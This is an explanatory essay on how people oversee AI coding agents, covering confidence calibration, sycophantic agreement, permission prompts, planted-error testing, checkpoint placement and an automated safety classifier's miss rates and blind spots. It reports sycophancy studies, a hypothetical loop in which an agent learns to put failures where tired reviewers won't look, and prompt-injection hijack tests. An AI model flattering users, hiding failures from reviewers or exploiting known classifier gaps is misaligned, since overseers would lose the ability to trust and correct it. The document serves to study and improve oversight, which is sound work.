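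*Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which explanations made people rely more on a model's answers, while sources helped them reject wrong ones. Both also made people less willing to ask follow-up questions. The result for sources is compatible with the research on made-up references if some people open the sources and others only notice that they are there.

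### Confidence in words

When a language model chooses an answer, it gives each possible answer a probability that users normally don't see. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared these probabilities with the confidence of people who saw only the model's written explanation. Across two experiments, 301 people each judged how likely 40 answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o were to be correct.

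In the first experiment, participants read the models' ordinary explanations. The researchers measured how often a randomly chosen correct answer received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50%. The models' own probabilities scored between 75% and 78%, but the participants' ratings scored only 59% or 60%. In Lee and See's terms, the participants' trust had poor resolution, although the models' probabilities contained information that could have improved it.

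Readers also overestimated how often the models answered multiple-choice questions correctly. This may be partly because the questions were chosen to include many on which the models had low confidence, so GPT-3.5 got only 55% of its set right and PaLM 2 got 50%. People used to easier questions would reasonably have expected better. But the choice of questions doesn't explain why readers were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

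In the second experiment, the researchers instructed the models to write that they were sure, somewhat sure or not sure, and to give a long explanation, a short one or none. Readers were more confident in the answers when the wording was more certain and when the explanations were longer. But longer explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. They scored 54% with long explanations and 57% with none.

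Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if a model's wording matched its confidence. They kept only the judgements where the two already matched, such as those where "not sure" accompanied a low probability. In these, readers' confidence was closer to the models' accuracy, and readers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But this was a simulation, and nobody used a model that consistently expressed its confidence this way, so the study can't show whether people would learn to ignore expressions of doubt after seeing them many times.

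Other early studies found that readers respond strongly to wording. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 92% of those that began "I'm completely sure it's". Reliance was less predictable for phrases in between, at 64% for "I believe it's" and only 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's". Zheng and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kim and colleagues, which found that first-person expressions of uncertainty, such as "I'm not sure, but", can reduce reliance. Whether this improves calibration depends on whether the model expresses doubt about the answers that are likely to be wrong.

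*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026) found that current models are overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest ones. If such a model reported its confidence faithfully, it would sound too sure about a difficult database migration and too hesitant about a simple edit. A developer who relied on its wording would underestimate how much riskier the migration was than the edit.

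### Agreement and flattery

People also tend to trust a model more when it agrees with them. Researchers call excessive agreement or flattery sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2026) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In three experiments with 2,405 participants, people trusted sycophantic models more and were more inclined to use them again.

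In one of these experiments, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model. An earlier version of the paper by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reports that those who talked to the sycophantic version rated their trust in the model's capability and reliability 8% higher, and their likelihood of using it again 13% higher.

However, the researchers had told the other version to treat the user's actions as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. The experiment therefore compared a model that sided with users against one that condemned them whatever they had done, and distrust of the second model may explain part of the difference. The result doesn't show how much more people trust a flattering model than one that judges each case on its merits.

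Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, came closer to testing this. They compared four versions of the same model: an ordinary one with no special instructions, two instructed to be sycophantic to different degrees, and an "objective" one instructed to put accuracy before agreement. When a simulated user repeatedly pushed for a wrong answer, the objective version ended with the right answer 82% of the time, the ordinary version 60% and the most sycophantic 9%.

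Two hundred people then each discussed policy questions, such as a ban on single-use plastics, with one of the four versions. They gave the objective version an average trust rating of 3.73 out of 5, compared with 4.26 for the ordinary one. They did not trust the sycophantic versions significantly more than the ordinary version, perhaps because the ordinary version already agreed with users so often.

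The participants discussed matters of opinion, so they had little chance to find out which version was more accurate. The study therefore doesn't show that people preferred a less accurate model after seeing its mistakes. The objective version may also have sounded colder, and the study could not separate the effect of that version's tone from the effect of its willingness to disagree.

Obvious flattery can also reduce trust. In an experiment with 224 people, Sun (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, varied whether a model paid compliments and whether it shifted its position towards the user's. Participants trusted the model less when it did both, but more when it shifted its position and kept a neutral tone. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) quotes a ChatGPT user who found the praise annoying and wrote, "I can't trust its evaluation."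 Agreement in a neutral tone may therefore be more misleading than obvious flattery, because users are less likely to recognise it as flattery.

Sycophancy makes a model a poor second reviewer. Naveed and Fain report a test in which the ordinary version of a model assessed arguments, mathematical work and poems, with and without a remark that the user really liked the work. Excluding ties, the assessment was more positive with the remark in 95% of comparisons. If a developer tells an agent that she likes a migration plan and then asks for its opinion, the agent may repeat her own view, and she may skip a check because the agent seems to have confirmed it.

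### When an agent stops to ask

An agent can also influence what its user pays attention to by stopping to ask a question. In Anthropic's usage study, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it.

Anthropic interprets this as a sign that the agent can to some extent recognise its own uncertainty, but acknowledges that it may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that features such as plan mode may affect the figures. In a sample of stops, the agent was offering a choice between approaches in 35% of cases and clarifying a vague or incomplete request in 13%. But in 12% it needed a password or other access, which is little evidence of whether it doubted its own work.

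A well-chosen question could help a busy user more than a permission prompt, because it draws attention to one decision among hundreds. Suppose an agent is about to delete a database column that looks unused and asks whether any program outside the project still reads it. The developer may know at once that the billing program does, but she could easily have missed the problem in a long list of commands.

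When an agent doesn't ask about a decision, the risk is that the user will assume the decision is safe. Joachim Meyer uses the term "reliance" for this response, in which people relax because an alarm is silent. In the invented example below, the agent asks questions two and a half times as often on complex tasks as on simple ones.

| | Simple tasks | Complex tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 1,000 | 1,000 |
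| Questions the agent asks | 20 | 50 |
| Mistakes its questions prevent | 5 | 40 |
| Mistakes it makes without asking | 5 | 60 |
| Share of decisions without a question that are wrong | 0.5% | 6.3% |

On complex tasks, 40 out of 50 of the agent's questions prevent a mistake, but the decisions it makes without asking are about twelve times as likely to be wrong as they are on simple tasks. Anthropic's data measure how often the agent asks, but not how often it is wrong when it doesn't, so users can't use the data to judge how much to trust the decisions it makes without asking.

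Zheng and colleagues tested how an AI assistant's questions affect whether users check its recommendations. They gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock or an apartment. Each decision had three parts, each with a fixed requirement. The assistant first asked half of the participants about their preferences on two of the parts. Everyone then received one correct recommendation and two that each broke a requirement.

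For example, the assistant might ask whether the participant wanted to install the lock herself. If she did, it would recommend a lock that she could install but that would take two weeks to arrive, even though a requirement printed on the same screen was delivery within one week.

| | No questions | Questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reading the recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
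| Correct recommendations accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty recommendations accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

Some of the extra acceptance was reasonable, because people who had answered questions got recommendations that fitted their preferences and so had less reason to ask for changes. But acceptance of faulty recommendations rose almost as much as acceptance of correct ones, so the questions did little to help people tell the two apart.

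People who had answered questions were also more likely to miss an error in a part the assistant had asked about. They accepted 60% of the recommendations with an error there, but only 43% of those with an error in the part it had not asked about. People who received no questions accepted a similar share, 39%, which suggests that not being asked about a part did little to increase people's trust in it. People seem to have thought a subject was settled once they had discussed it, or the recommendation may have looked right because it followed their answer.

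The developer with the unused column could be falsely reassured in the same way. After she tells the agent about the billing program, she may feel that they have dealt with the column and not notice that the revised migration still renames it. However, Zheng's participants made imaginary purchases, so they had nothing to lose, and their assistant asked about preferences. A question about a specific danger might make people more careful, but the experiment did not test this.

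General trust in the assistant did not differ significantly between the two groups, although participants who had answered questions felt less need to double-check.

### Agents that users help to design

Users may also trust an agent more because they helped to shape it. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, Fell (2026) worked with 12 people in the UK on agents meant to represent their views on household energy. A language model wrote a description of each person from a survey. In an interview, each participant corrected their description and compared the agent's answers to three scenarios with their own. If the answers clearly differed, Fell used the participant's comments to revise the description and repeated the test.

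Afterwards, ten of the twelve participants strongly agreed that their agent represented their preferences well. Fell then compared the participants' answers to a new set of scenarios with their agents' answers. Some agents always took the same side as their owner, while others almost never did. The agents' answers were also more alike than the people's, and none were neutral. Whenever an agent and its owner disagreed about a proposal to slow electric car charging, the agent was the one in favour.

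Fell calls the process an "overtrust engine". Participants saw the agent improve on scenarios they had used to correct it, which was poor evidence of how it would do on new ones. They never saw its answers to the new scenarios. Fell suggests people may also have wanted an agent they had helped to make to succeed. Some changed their minds to match the agent, which makes an agent look more accurate even if it hasn't changed.

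The study supports this explanation only weakly. It was small and had no comparison group that was given a finished agent, so it can't show that taking part raised anyone's trust. The participants also had few settled opinions about energy policy and might themselves have answered differently on another day.

Many developers write standing instructions for a coding agent and revise them until it handles a few familiar tasks correctly. They can learn more about its reliability by testing it on tasks they did not use to write the instructions.

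### What developers ask of their models

The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution, which describes how the company wants its model Claude to behave, accepts that people will depend on AI for things they can't check themselves, as they do on an encyclopedia. It says their trust should respond to how reliable the AI is. It also says Claude should be accurate about its own confidence, avoid flattery, and not encourage reliance that people would reject on reflection.

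OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, told models in its late 2025 versions to express uncertainty when the uncertainty would or should affect what the user does. This is close to the threshold rule for checking, since a doubt matters most when it is large enough to make a check worthwhile. It also told models not to flatter users, agree with them all the time, or encourage emotional dependence.

These are statements of intent, and models don't necessarily follow them. Moore found that current models are overconfident on hard tasks, and a model with this problem can't accurately state its chances of being right just because it is instructed to. Training that relies on users' approval could also reward the opposite behaviour.

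### How tired reviewers could train an agent

This could happen through the feedback loop that Mitchell and colleagues describe. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads well, training on their approvals will favour work that is easy to approve, and each round will make the next round of approvals less informative. Developers often judge deployed agents by how many tasks they complete and how often users object, and these signals could have the same effect.

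Even if nobody intends this result, it can arise whenever approval, which is easy to measure, differs from the correct and properly checked work the developer wants. Mitchell and colleagues compare it to reward hacking, where a system earns a high score without doing what the score was supposed to measure. They also warn that an agent that can predict what its reviewer won't inspect could learn to put its failures there.

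Parts of the argument have some support. Late in a session, the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved dangerous commands almost as readily as ordinary users approve requests in general, so their approvals would hardly help a training system distinguish dangerous commands from harmless ones. Naveed and Fain also found that people can give lower ratings to the version of a model that is more accurate under pressure.

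But the loop is hypothetical, and Mitchell and colleagues themselves call it "potential". Developers could leave such approvals out of training or give them less weight. Mitchell and colleagues also point out that developers increasingly use feedback from AI in place of human ratings, and see this as a further reason not to count on people to correct a model. Replacing human ratings would also weaken this loop, because it depends on human approvals.

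One suggested way to look for signs of the loop is to plant known errors and track whether an agent's output becomes more confident or easier to skim as its users show signs of fatigue. A link between fatigue and style would not prove the argument, because tired users may ask for shorter summaries.

To test Mitchell and colleagues' central claim directly, researchers could train one copy of a model on approvals from reviewers who catch most planted errors, and another on approvals from reviewers who miss most of them. They would then plant the same errors in both models' work and give it to new reviewers who don't know which model produced it. If the claim is right, the new reviewers should miss more errors in the second model's work.

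## What makes people check better, and when software should check instead

Errors survive review for different reasons, so a remedy can target a user's trust, her willingness to check, or the quality of her checks. The choice matters because telling a developer to read every command won't help if she already does. Training with an aid that fails made people more willing to check. Clearer displays were meant to improve the quality of their checks but have had little success so far.

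### Giving the work back for ten minutes

One way to keep people alert to a task is to make them do it themselves from time to time. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested this with the same kind of flight simulation as the earlier gauge experiments. Automation normally handled the gauges during three half-hour sessions, but one group took them over for ten minutes in the middle of the second. In another group, only those who had monitored poorly until then took over. The remaining participants never did.

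All the groups caught few of the automation's failures in the first 40 minutes. The two groups that then took over the task manually for ten minutes caught significantly more afterward. The experiment ended 40 minutes after the manual work, so it can't show whether the effect would last a week.

The manual period probably made people more willing to check. They already knew how to read a gauge, but while the automation corrected most faults, they had little reason to notice how many there were.

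The drawback is that people temporarily lose the automation's help. Parasuraman and colleagues found in their 1992 experiment that this help became less valuable with practice, so experienced operators may lose less. A developer could apply the idea by writing every tenth database migration by hand. If that takes two hours, compared with 15 minutes to delegate and review one, the extra time averages about ten minutes per migration. Writing some migrations by hand would also slow the loss of skill that Bainbridge described, but it may not remind her of the particular mistakes that agents make.

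Engineers call automation "adaptive" if it can switch itself on and off. *The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) Program* (Morrison, 1993) distinguishes systems that switch in response to outside events from those that respond to the operator's measured performance. The second kind would spare careful developers the extra work, but a company could use it only if it knew which errors each developer had missed. Mitchell and colleagues recommend simpler measures for overseers of AI agents, such as rotating reviewers and training them to recognise their own fatigue, but have not tested these measures.

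### Making people answer for accuracy

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (2000) tested whether accountability makes people check more. Students flew a simulation with an unreliable automated aid, and some expected to have to justify their performance afterwards. Those accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors. Being accountable for something else, such as how well they tracked the target, did not have this effect.

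Accountability imposed by experimenters helped professionals less than students. Mosier and colleagues found that it made no significant difference to how airline pilots performed in a simulator. Pilots who said they felt accountable for how they worked with the automation double-checked it more and made fewer errors, but careful pilots may be more likely to describe themselves as accountable. Imposed accountability may have had little effect because pilots already feel responsible for a flight, which would leave them less room to improve than students.

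The lesson from the students is that a company should be careful about what it holds people accountable for. A manager who asks only whether a feature shipped on Friday makes developers accountable for speed, while one who asks them to explain why they approved a migration gives them a reason to read it. Asking for explanations takes review time and may lead people to refuse harmless actions to protect themselves. It also can't improve a check when the problem isn't visible in the prompt, as when an agent asks to send a harmless-looking file that contains raw invoices.

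Among other measures, Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to design them so that overseers can remain aware of automation bias. An ordinary coding agent would not usually count as high-risk. As passed in 2024, the Act was to apply this rule to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it to no later than December 2027 for most of these systems and August 2028 for those built into regulated products, so the date depends on whether that delay has become law. Awareness alone is a weak remedy, since teaching students about automation bias in Skitka's experiment reduced only their commission errors. Mitchell and colleagues add that rules of this kind barely address whether overseers can realistically do what the rules require.

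### Deciding before seeing the advice

People who see a machine's answer before forming their own tend to be influenced by it. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021) tried to prevent this with what they called cognitive forcing. They asked 199 people to make meals healthier by replacing a high-carbohydrate ingredient, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some people saw the suggestion immediately, with an explanation or a note about its uncertainty. Others had to choose an ingredient before seeing the suggestion, wait for it to appear, or click to request it.

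People using the forcing designs followed wrong suggestions less often than those who saw the advice straight away, although they still followed some. The designs mainly helped people who enjoy thinking hard. Users gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most, which gives software companies a reason not to build them and users a reason to switch them off.

Deciding on an answer before seeing the AI's makes people think harder, and it probably also improves the quality of their checks. A developer who lists the tables a migration should change before she opens the agent's version can compare it with her list. If she reads the agent's version first, she may not think of a table it left out.

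This method would take too long to use on every permission prompt. At 30 seconds each, 200 prompts a day would take an hour and forty minutes. Ten important decisions would take only five minutes, so the method suits plans and irreversible actions better than routine commands.

### Planting errors for reviewers to find

Reviewers miss rare errors partly because they hardly ever see one. Airports deal with this by using software that occasionally adds the image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray images of passengers' bags that a screener is examining. The screener learns straight away whether she caught it, and her employer gets a record of her detection rate.

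Employers can use these records to see when reviewers are struggling. Renata Meuter and Philippe Lacherez (2016) studied four months of planted images at an airport. Screeners caught fewer of them in longer shifts when many bags were passing through, and the decline appeared within the first ten minutes of these busy shifts. An employer who assumed that attention lasts half an hour would have scheduled breaks too late.

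It is harder to show that planted images make screeners better. The best evidence comes from Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2013), who tested 125 newly trained US airport screeners on simulated bags as part of their final evaluation. At first, no more than one bag in 20 contained a threat, and the screeners got no feedback. Then half the bags did, and the screeners got feedback on every answer. When threats became rare again, the screeners caught more of them than they had at the start.

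Practice may explain some of the improvement. The screeners had also become more willing to call a bag dangerous, which means someone has to search more harmless bags. Still, as in the experiment where operators took over the gauges, people monitored better after a short period in which they met many more problems than usual. Seeing more problems may mainly have made them more willing to look, or readier to report what they saw.

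A company could plant dangerous requests among an agent's permission prompts, as Anthropic did with its paid testers, and make sure they never run. If one real request in 1,000 is dangerous, planting one for every 100 requests would make dangerous requests about eleven times as common. A developer who answers 200 prompts a day would see about two planted ones.

She would lose little time, but measuring her performance would take a while. If she caught 10 of 20 planted requests, the 95% confidence interval for her detection rate would run from about 30% to 70%, so after two weeks the company would still not know whether she was a good reviewer. It would learn more by combining a whole team's results. The planted errors also have to resemble real ones. If every test is an attempt to delete the home folder, developers will learn to spot that command and may still approve a subtler one. They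 may also resent the tests, or mistake a real danger for another test.

### Fewer checkpoints in better places

Planting errors makes the existing prompts more informative. Another approach is to ask for fewer checks and choose carefully when to ask. Yan found that asking less often is not enough by itself. Letting a model approve the routine actions cut the average time people spent on their decisions from 142 seconds to 120, but people were no better at blocking unrequested actions.

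Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, worked out where checks would save the most time. They first watched eight people supervise commercial agents that showed their results only at the end. When something looked wrong, people usually read from the beginning until they found the first mistake, told the agent how to fix it and waited while it redid everything from there. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end, but one also said he would rather do the work himself than check every step.

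The researchers turned this behaviour into a formula. In simplified form, the expected time from one checkpoint to the end of the task is

time to check + P(no error) × time for the rest + the sum, over each step where the first error could occur, of P(first error there) × (time to find it, fix it, redo the work and finish).

A program works backwards from the end of the task and chooses the checkpoints that make the total as small as possible.

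One of the study's tasks shows the trade-off. The agent filled a shopping cart in eight steps of about 20 seconds each. If the agent makes a mistake at step 2 and the user checks only at the end, it has to redo seven steps. If she also checks after step 4, it has to redo only three, which saves about 80 seconds. But if the mistake comes at step 7, the earlier check saves no repeated work.

Whether the extra look is worthwhile depends on how reliable the agent is. Zhou and colleagues assumed that the agent got each shopping step right 87.5% of the time, so it had a 41% chance of making at least one error in the first four steps. A look after step 4 would save about 33 seconds of repeated work on average. With an agent that got 99% of steps right, it would save about three seconds, which is probably less than the look would take.

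The researchers then tested their schedule with 48 people, who supervised simulated agents on shopping, image editing and a cooking game. Each person did every kind of task twice, once with checkpoints along the way and once with a single check at the end. Checkpoints cut the average time from 265 seconds to 229 (13.5%). They cut it by about 29% when the error came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late.

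Of the 48 participants, 39 preferred the checkpoints and seven preferred a single check at the end. Each check also took 38% less time, because people had fewer steps to look back over. That could make the checks better, but the results cover time and preference, not whether people caught more errors. Preference may be a poor substitute for measuring errors caught, since users liked the most effective cognitive forcing designs least.

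The study also doesn't show that checkpoints are better than approving every action, because it compared them only with a check at the end. Its agents made an error in six of every seven trials, so participants had reason to expect one. With a current coding agent, most checkpoints would reveal no error, and people might start clicking through them as they do with permission prompts.

Another weakness of the schedule is that once a user has confirmed a step, the program treats everything before it as correct. Yet people failed to identify an error in five of the 40 trials in the first part of the research. Zhou and colleagues also suggest updating the agent's estimated reliability as it works. If the program counts unnoticed failures as successes, it will ask for fewer and fewer checks, much as an overtrusting user gradually stops checking.

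An advantage of the schedule is that it doesn't depend on the user's trust. Participants thought shopping was simple and needed few checks, although the agent often failed at it. A program that uses real error rates would prompt them to check more often than they would have chosen to. The program must still account for harm as well as time, and Zhou and colleagues suggest compulsory checks before high-stakes actions.

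Salerno and colleagues recommend that checkpoints make clear whether an action can be undone and let users reject a whole approach instead of only one action. Being able to reject the whole approach would have helped the developer whose agent kept working after several refusals.

### Using the time spent waiting

A developer often has a minute or two free while an agent works, but may spend it on email. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) presents Sidecar, an assistant designed to make use of these waits. It sits next to the agent's chat and points out choices the agent made without instructions, such as a formula for how many dishes a party needs. It also suggests ideas, and users can ask it questions without risk of changing the agent's work.

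Sixteen employees of a large technology company used agents to make videos or web tools, with and without Sidecar. The typical wait was a little over a minute. Participants spent 13% of their waiting time on other browser tabs when they had Sidecar and 35% when they didn't. Six discovered an unwanted decision while the agent was still working, and one pointed out that this could let a user stop a run early.

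Sidecar makes people more willing to check an agent's work, because it makes watching the agent more interesting, and helps them check it better, because they find the agent's own record hard to read. But it also raised participants' median rating of mental demand from 2.5 to 5 on a seven-point scale. Some felt that the suggestions came too fast, and a designer with no coding background saw no use in the technical decisions it showed her. Novelty was part of the appeal for five participants, so people might pay less attention to Sidecar after a month.

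Pu and colleagues didn't plant errors, so nobody knows what share of bad decisions users caught. Many participants also watched Sidecar instead of the code. Another AI model chooses what Sidecar displays, so users who rely on Sidecar could miss any decision the model leaves out.

### Replacing most prompts with an automated check

An automated check goes further because it also makes the decision for the user. On 7 August 2026, Anthropic announced that new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. Users who had set a different default kept it, and customers on the Enterprise plan or the API still had to opt in. In October, the company said it would also make auto mode the default in most of its Claude apps.

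According to Anthropic's earlier description, auto mode lets the agent read files and edit those inside the project without a check. The classifier checks riskier actions, such as shell commands. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision.

The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick answer that leans towards blocking. In Anthropic's early tests, it blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of real cases where the agent had gone too far. The second stage reasons about the flagged actions. Adding it cut wrongful blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%, so Anthropic accepted more misses in return for fewer interruptions. With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

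When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual prompts.

The first reason for the change is that people were reviewing badly. The classifier stopped far more of the planted commands than Anthropic's paid testers did, and it did not get worse as sessions went on. About 43% of users also had a rule that let the agent run any program in a language such as Python without asking, so those commands often went unchecked. Auto mode suspends such rules so that the classifier can judge the commands.

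Tests by an outside safety company, Apollo Research, support parts of the case. Apollo inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. It also improved on attacks that Anthropic had never seen, so the company had not merely fitted it to known examples.

Another company, Trajectory Labs, tried to hijack the agent with hidden instructions in 72 scenarios, ten times each, and never succeeded against Anthropic's newest models in auto mode. But only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the same models without auto mode. The models' own resistance therefore explains most of the result, and the test provides little evidence about how much protection the classifier adds.

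A classifier also changes when a user's own check is worthwhile. If it stops a share s of harmful actions, the earlier threshold rule becomes

p × (1 − s) × d × L > c.

Without the classifier, a 15-second check that caught half of all harmful commands was worthwhile if the chance of a five-hour repair was above 1 in 600. If the classifier stops 83% of harmful commands, that threshold rises to about 1 in 102. It rises further if the remaining commands are hard to recognise. The paid testers caught only about 5% of the commands the classifier missed, which would raise the threshold to about 1 in 11.

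The same calculation gives about 1 in 1,100 for a loss equal to 500 hours of work. A developer therefore has good reason to leave routine commands to the classifier and still check changes to a customer database herself. Anthropic likewise advises reviewing high-stakes changes personally, and it acknowledged that switching to auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who already reviews every action carefully.

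### The comparison of flagged sessions

Auto mode also did better in Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions from May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

The sessions came from accounts that had agreed to share their data. For each session, a model graded how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action and rated the harm from 0 to 10. Serious harm meant a rating of 7 or above, such as for deleting rows from a live database. The gap appeared at every level of severity Anthropic tested, so it doesn't depend on the cutoff of 7.

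These figures are shares of flagged sessions, but a user wants to know the risk in any session. An invented example shows that the two can differ greatly.

| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Flagged sessions | 1,000 | 2,625 |
| Flagged sessions with serious unrequested harm | 63 | 63 |
| Share of flagged sessions | 6.3% | 2.4% |
| Share of all sessions | 0.063% | 0.063% |

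Here both modes are equally dangerous, yet the percentages match the published ones. The only difference is that the safety systems flagged more auto mode sessions, mostly for minor problems. This could happen if those sessions were longer, giving the agent more chances to do something that looks suspicious. The error could also go the other way, with auto mode safer than the published figures suggest. Anthropic could largely settle the question by publishing how many sessions in each mode its systems examined and flagged.

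Even with those numbers, the two groups of users might differ, because people chose their own mode. Developers responsible for live databases may have kept manual approval because a mistake would do a lot of damage. Their sessions would then contain more serious harm however well they reviewed actions. People who tried auto mode may have been unusually interested in safety and kept better backups. Companies that adopted auto mode early may have used it for work that was easy to undo.

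Manual approval mode also didn't guarantee that a person had approved the harmful action, because the user may have had a rule that let Python programs run without a prompt. If such a program deleted the data, the session is evidence against broad rules rather than against human review.

A randomized trial would avoid most of these problems. Anthropic could assign willing users to one mode or the other and grade a random sample of all their sessions. Serious harm is rare, so the trial would have to be large, but the company has enough users. Until then, the planted commands are better evidence that the classifier catches more than people do, because both were given the same commands.

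### Trusting the checker

The main objection to the change is that users still have to calibrate their trust, now in the classifier as well as the agent. If a developer relaxes because the classifier has blocked nothing, her trust is calibrated only if she knows roughly how much it misses.

A user can't tell from her own experience how much to trust a classifier that blocks harmful actions. She may see what it blocks, but she won't see what it misses unless the damage comes to light later. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, and the classifier catches 83% of harmful actions and wrongly blocks 0.4% of the others, about five in six blocks will be mistakes. She will trust the classifier too much if she assumes every block prevented harm, and she may trust it too little if she looks into a few blocks and finds harmless commands.

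In the gauge experiments, people monitored poorly when the automation's reliability stayed constant. A developer who once read some of her permission prompts may read none after a few months of auto mode. When Claude Code returns to manual prompts after repeated blocks, she will be out of practice. She should read those prompts with special care, since they are much more likely than ordinary ones to involve a real danger.

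However, a classifier is easier to measure than a person. A tester can plant thousands of commands, publish one detection rate for everyone and repeat the test whenever the classifier changes. A developer seldom knows her own detection rate, which may drop during the afternoon. It should therefore be easier to calibrate trust in one well-tested checker than in every agent and every tired reviewer.

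This works only if the published rate applies to the user's own work. Anthropic's tests imply that the classifier catches 83% of real cases of overreach, 89% of planted commands and 93% of Apollo's attacks. The rate might differ again for a developer with an unusual set of tools, so it helps to know what kind of mistakes the classifier makes. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, an instruction to "clean up" a proposed code change does not give permission to overwrite the project's shared history. A user who knows this can give more precise instructions.

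The developer also needs to know what the classifier doesn't check. It screens for harmful actions, but the agent can edit project files without its approval because version control can restore the old ones. The agent can therefore write a migration that deletes the wrong column, and the classifier won't review the file when the agent saves it. Although auto mode may have spared the developer forty prompts, she still has to read the migration before running it herself a week later, because the classifier won't check it then either.
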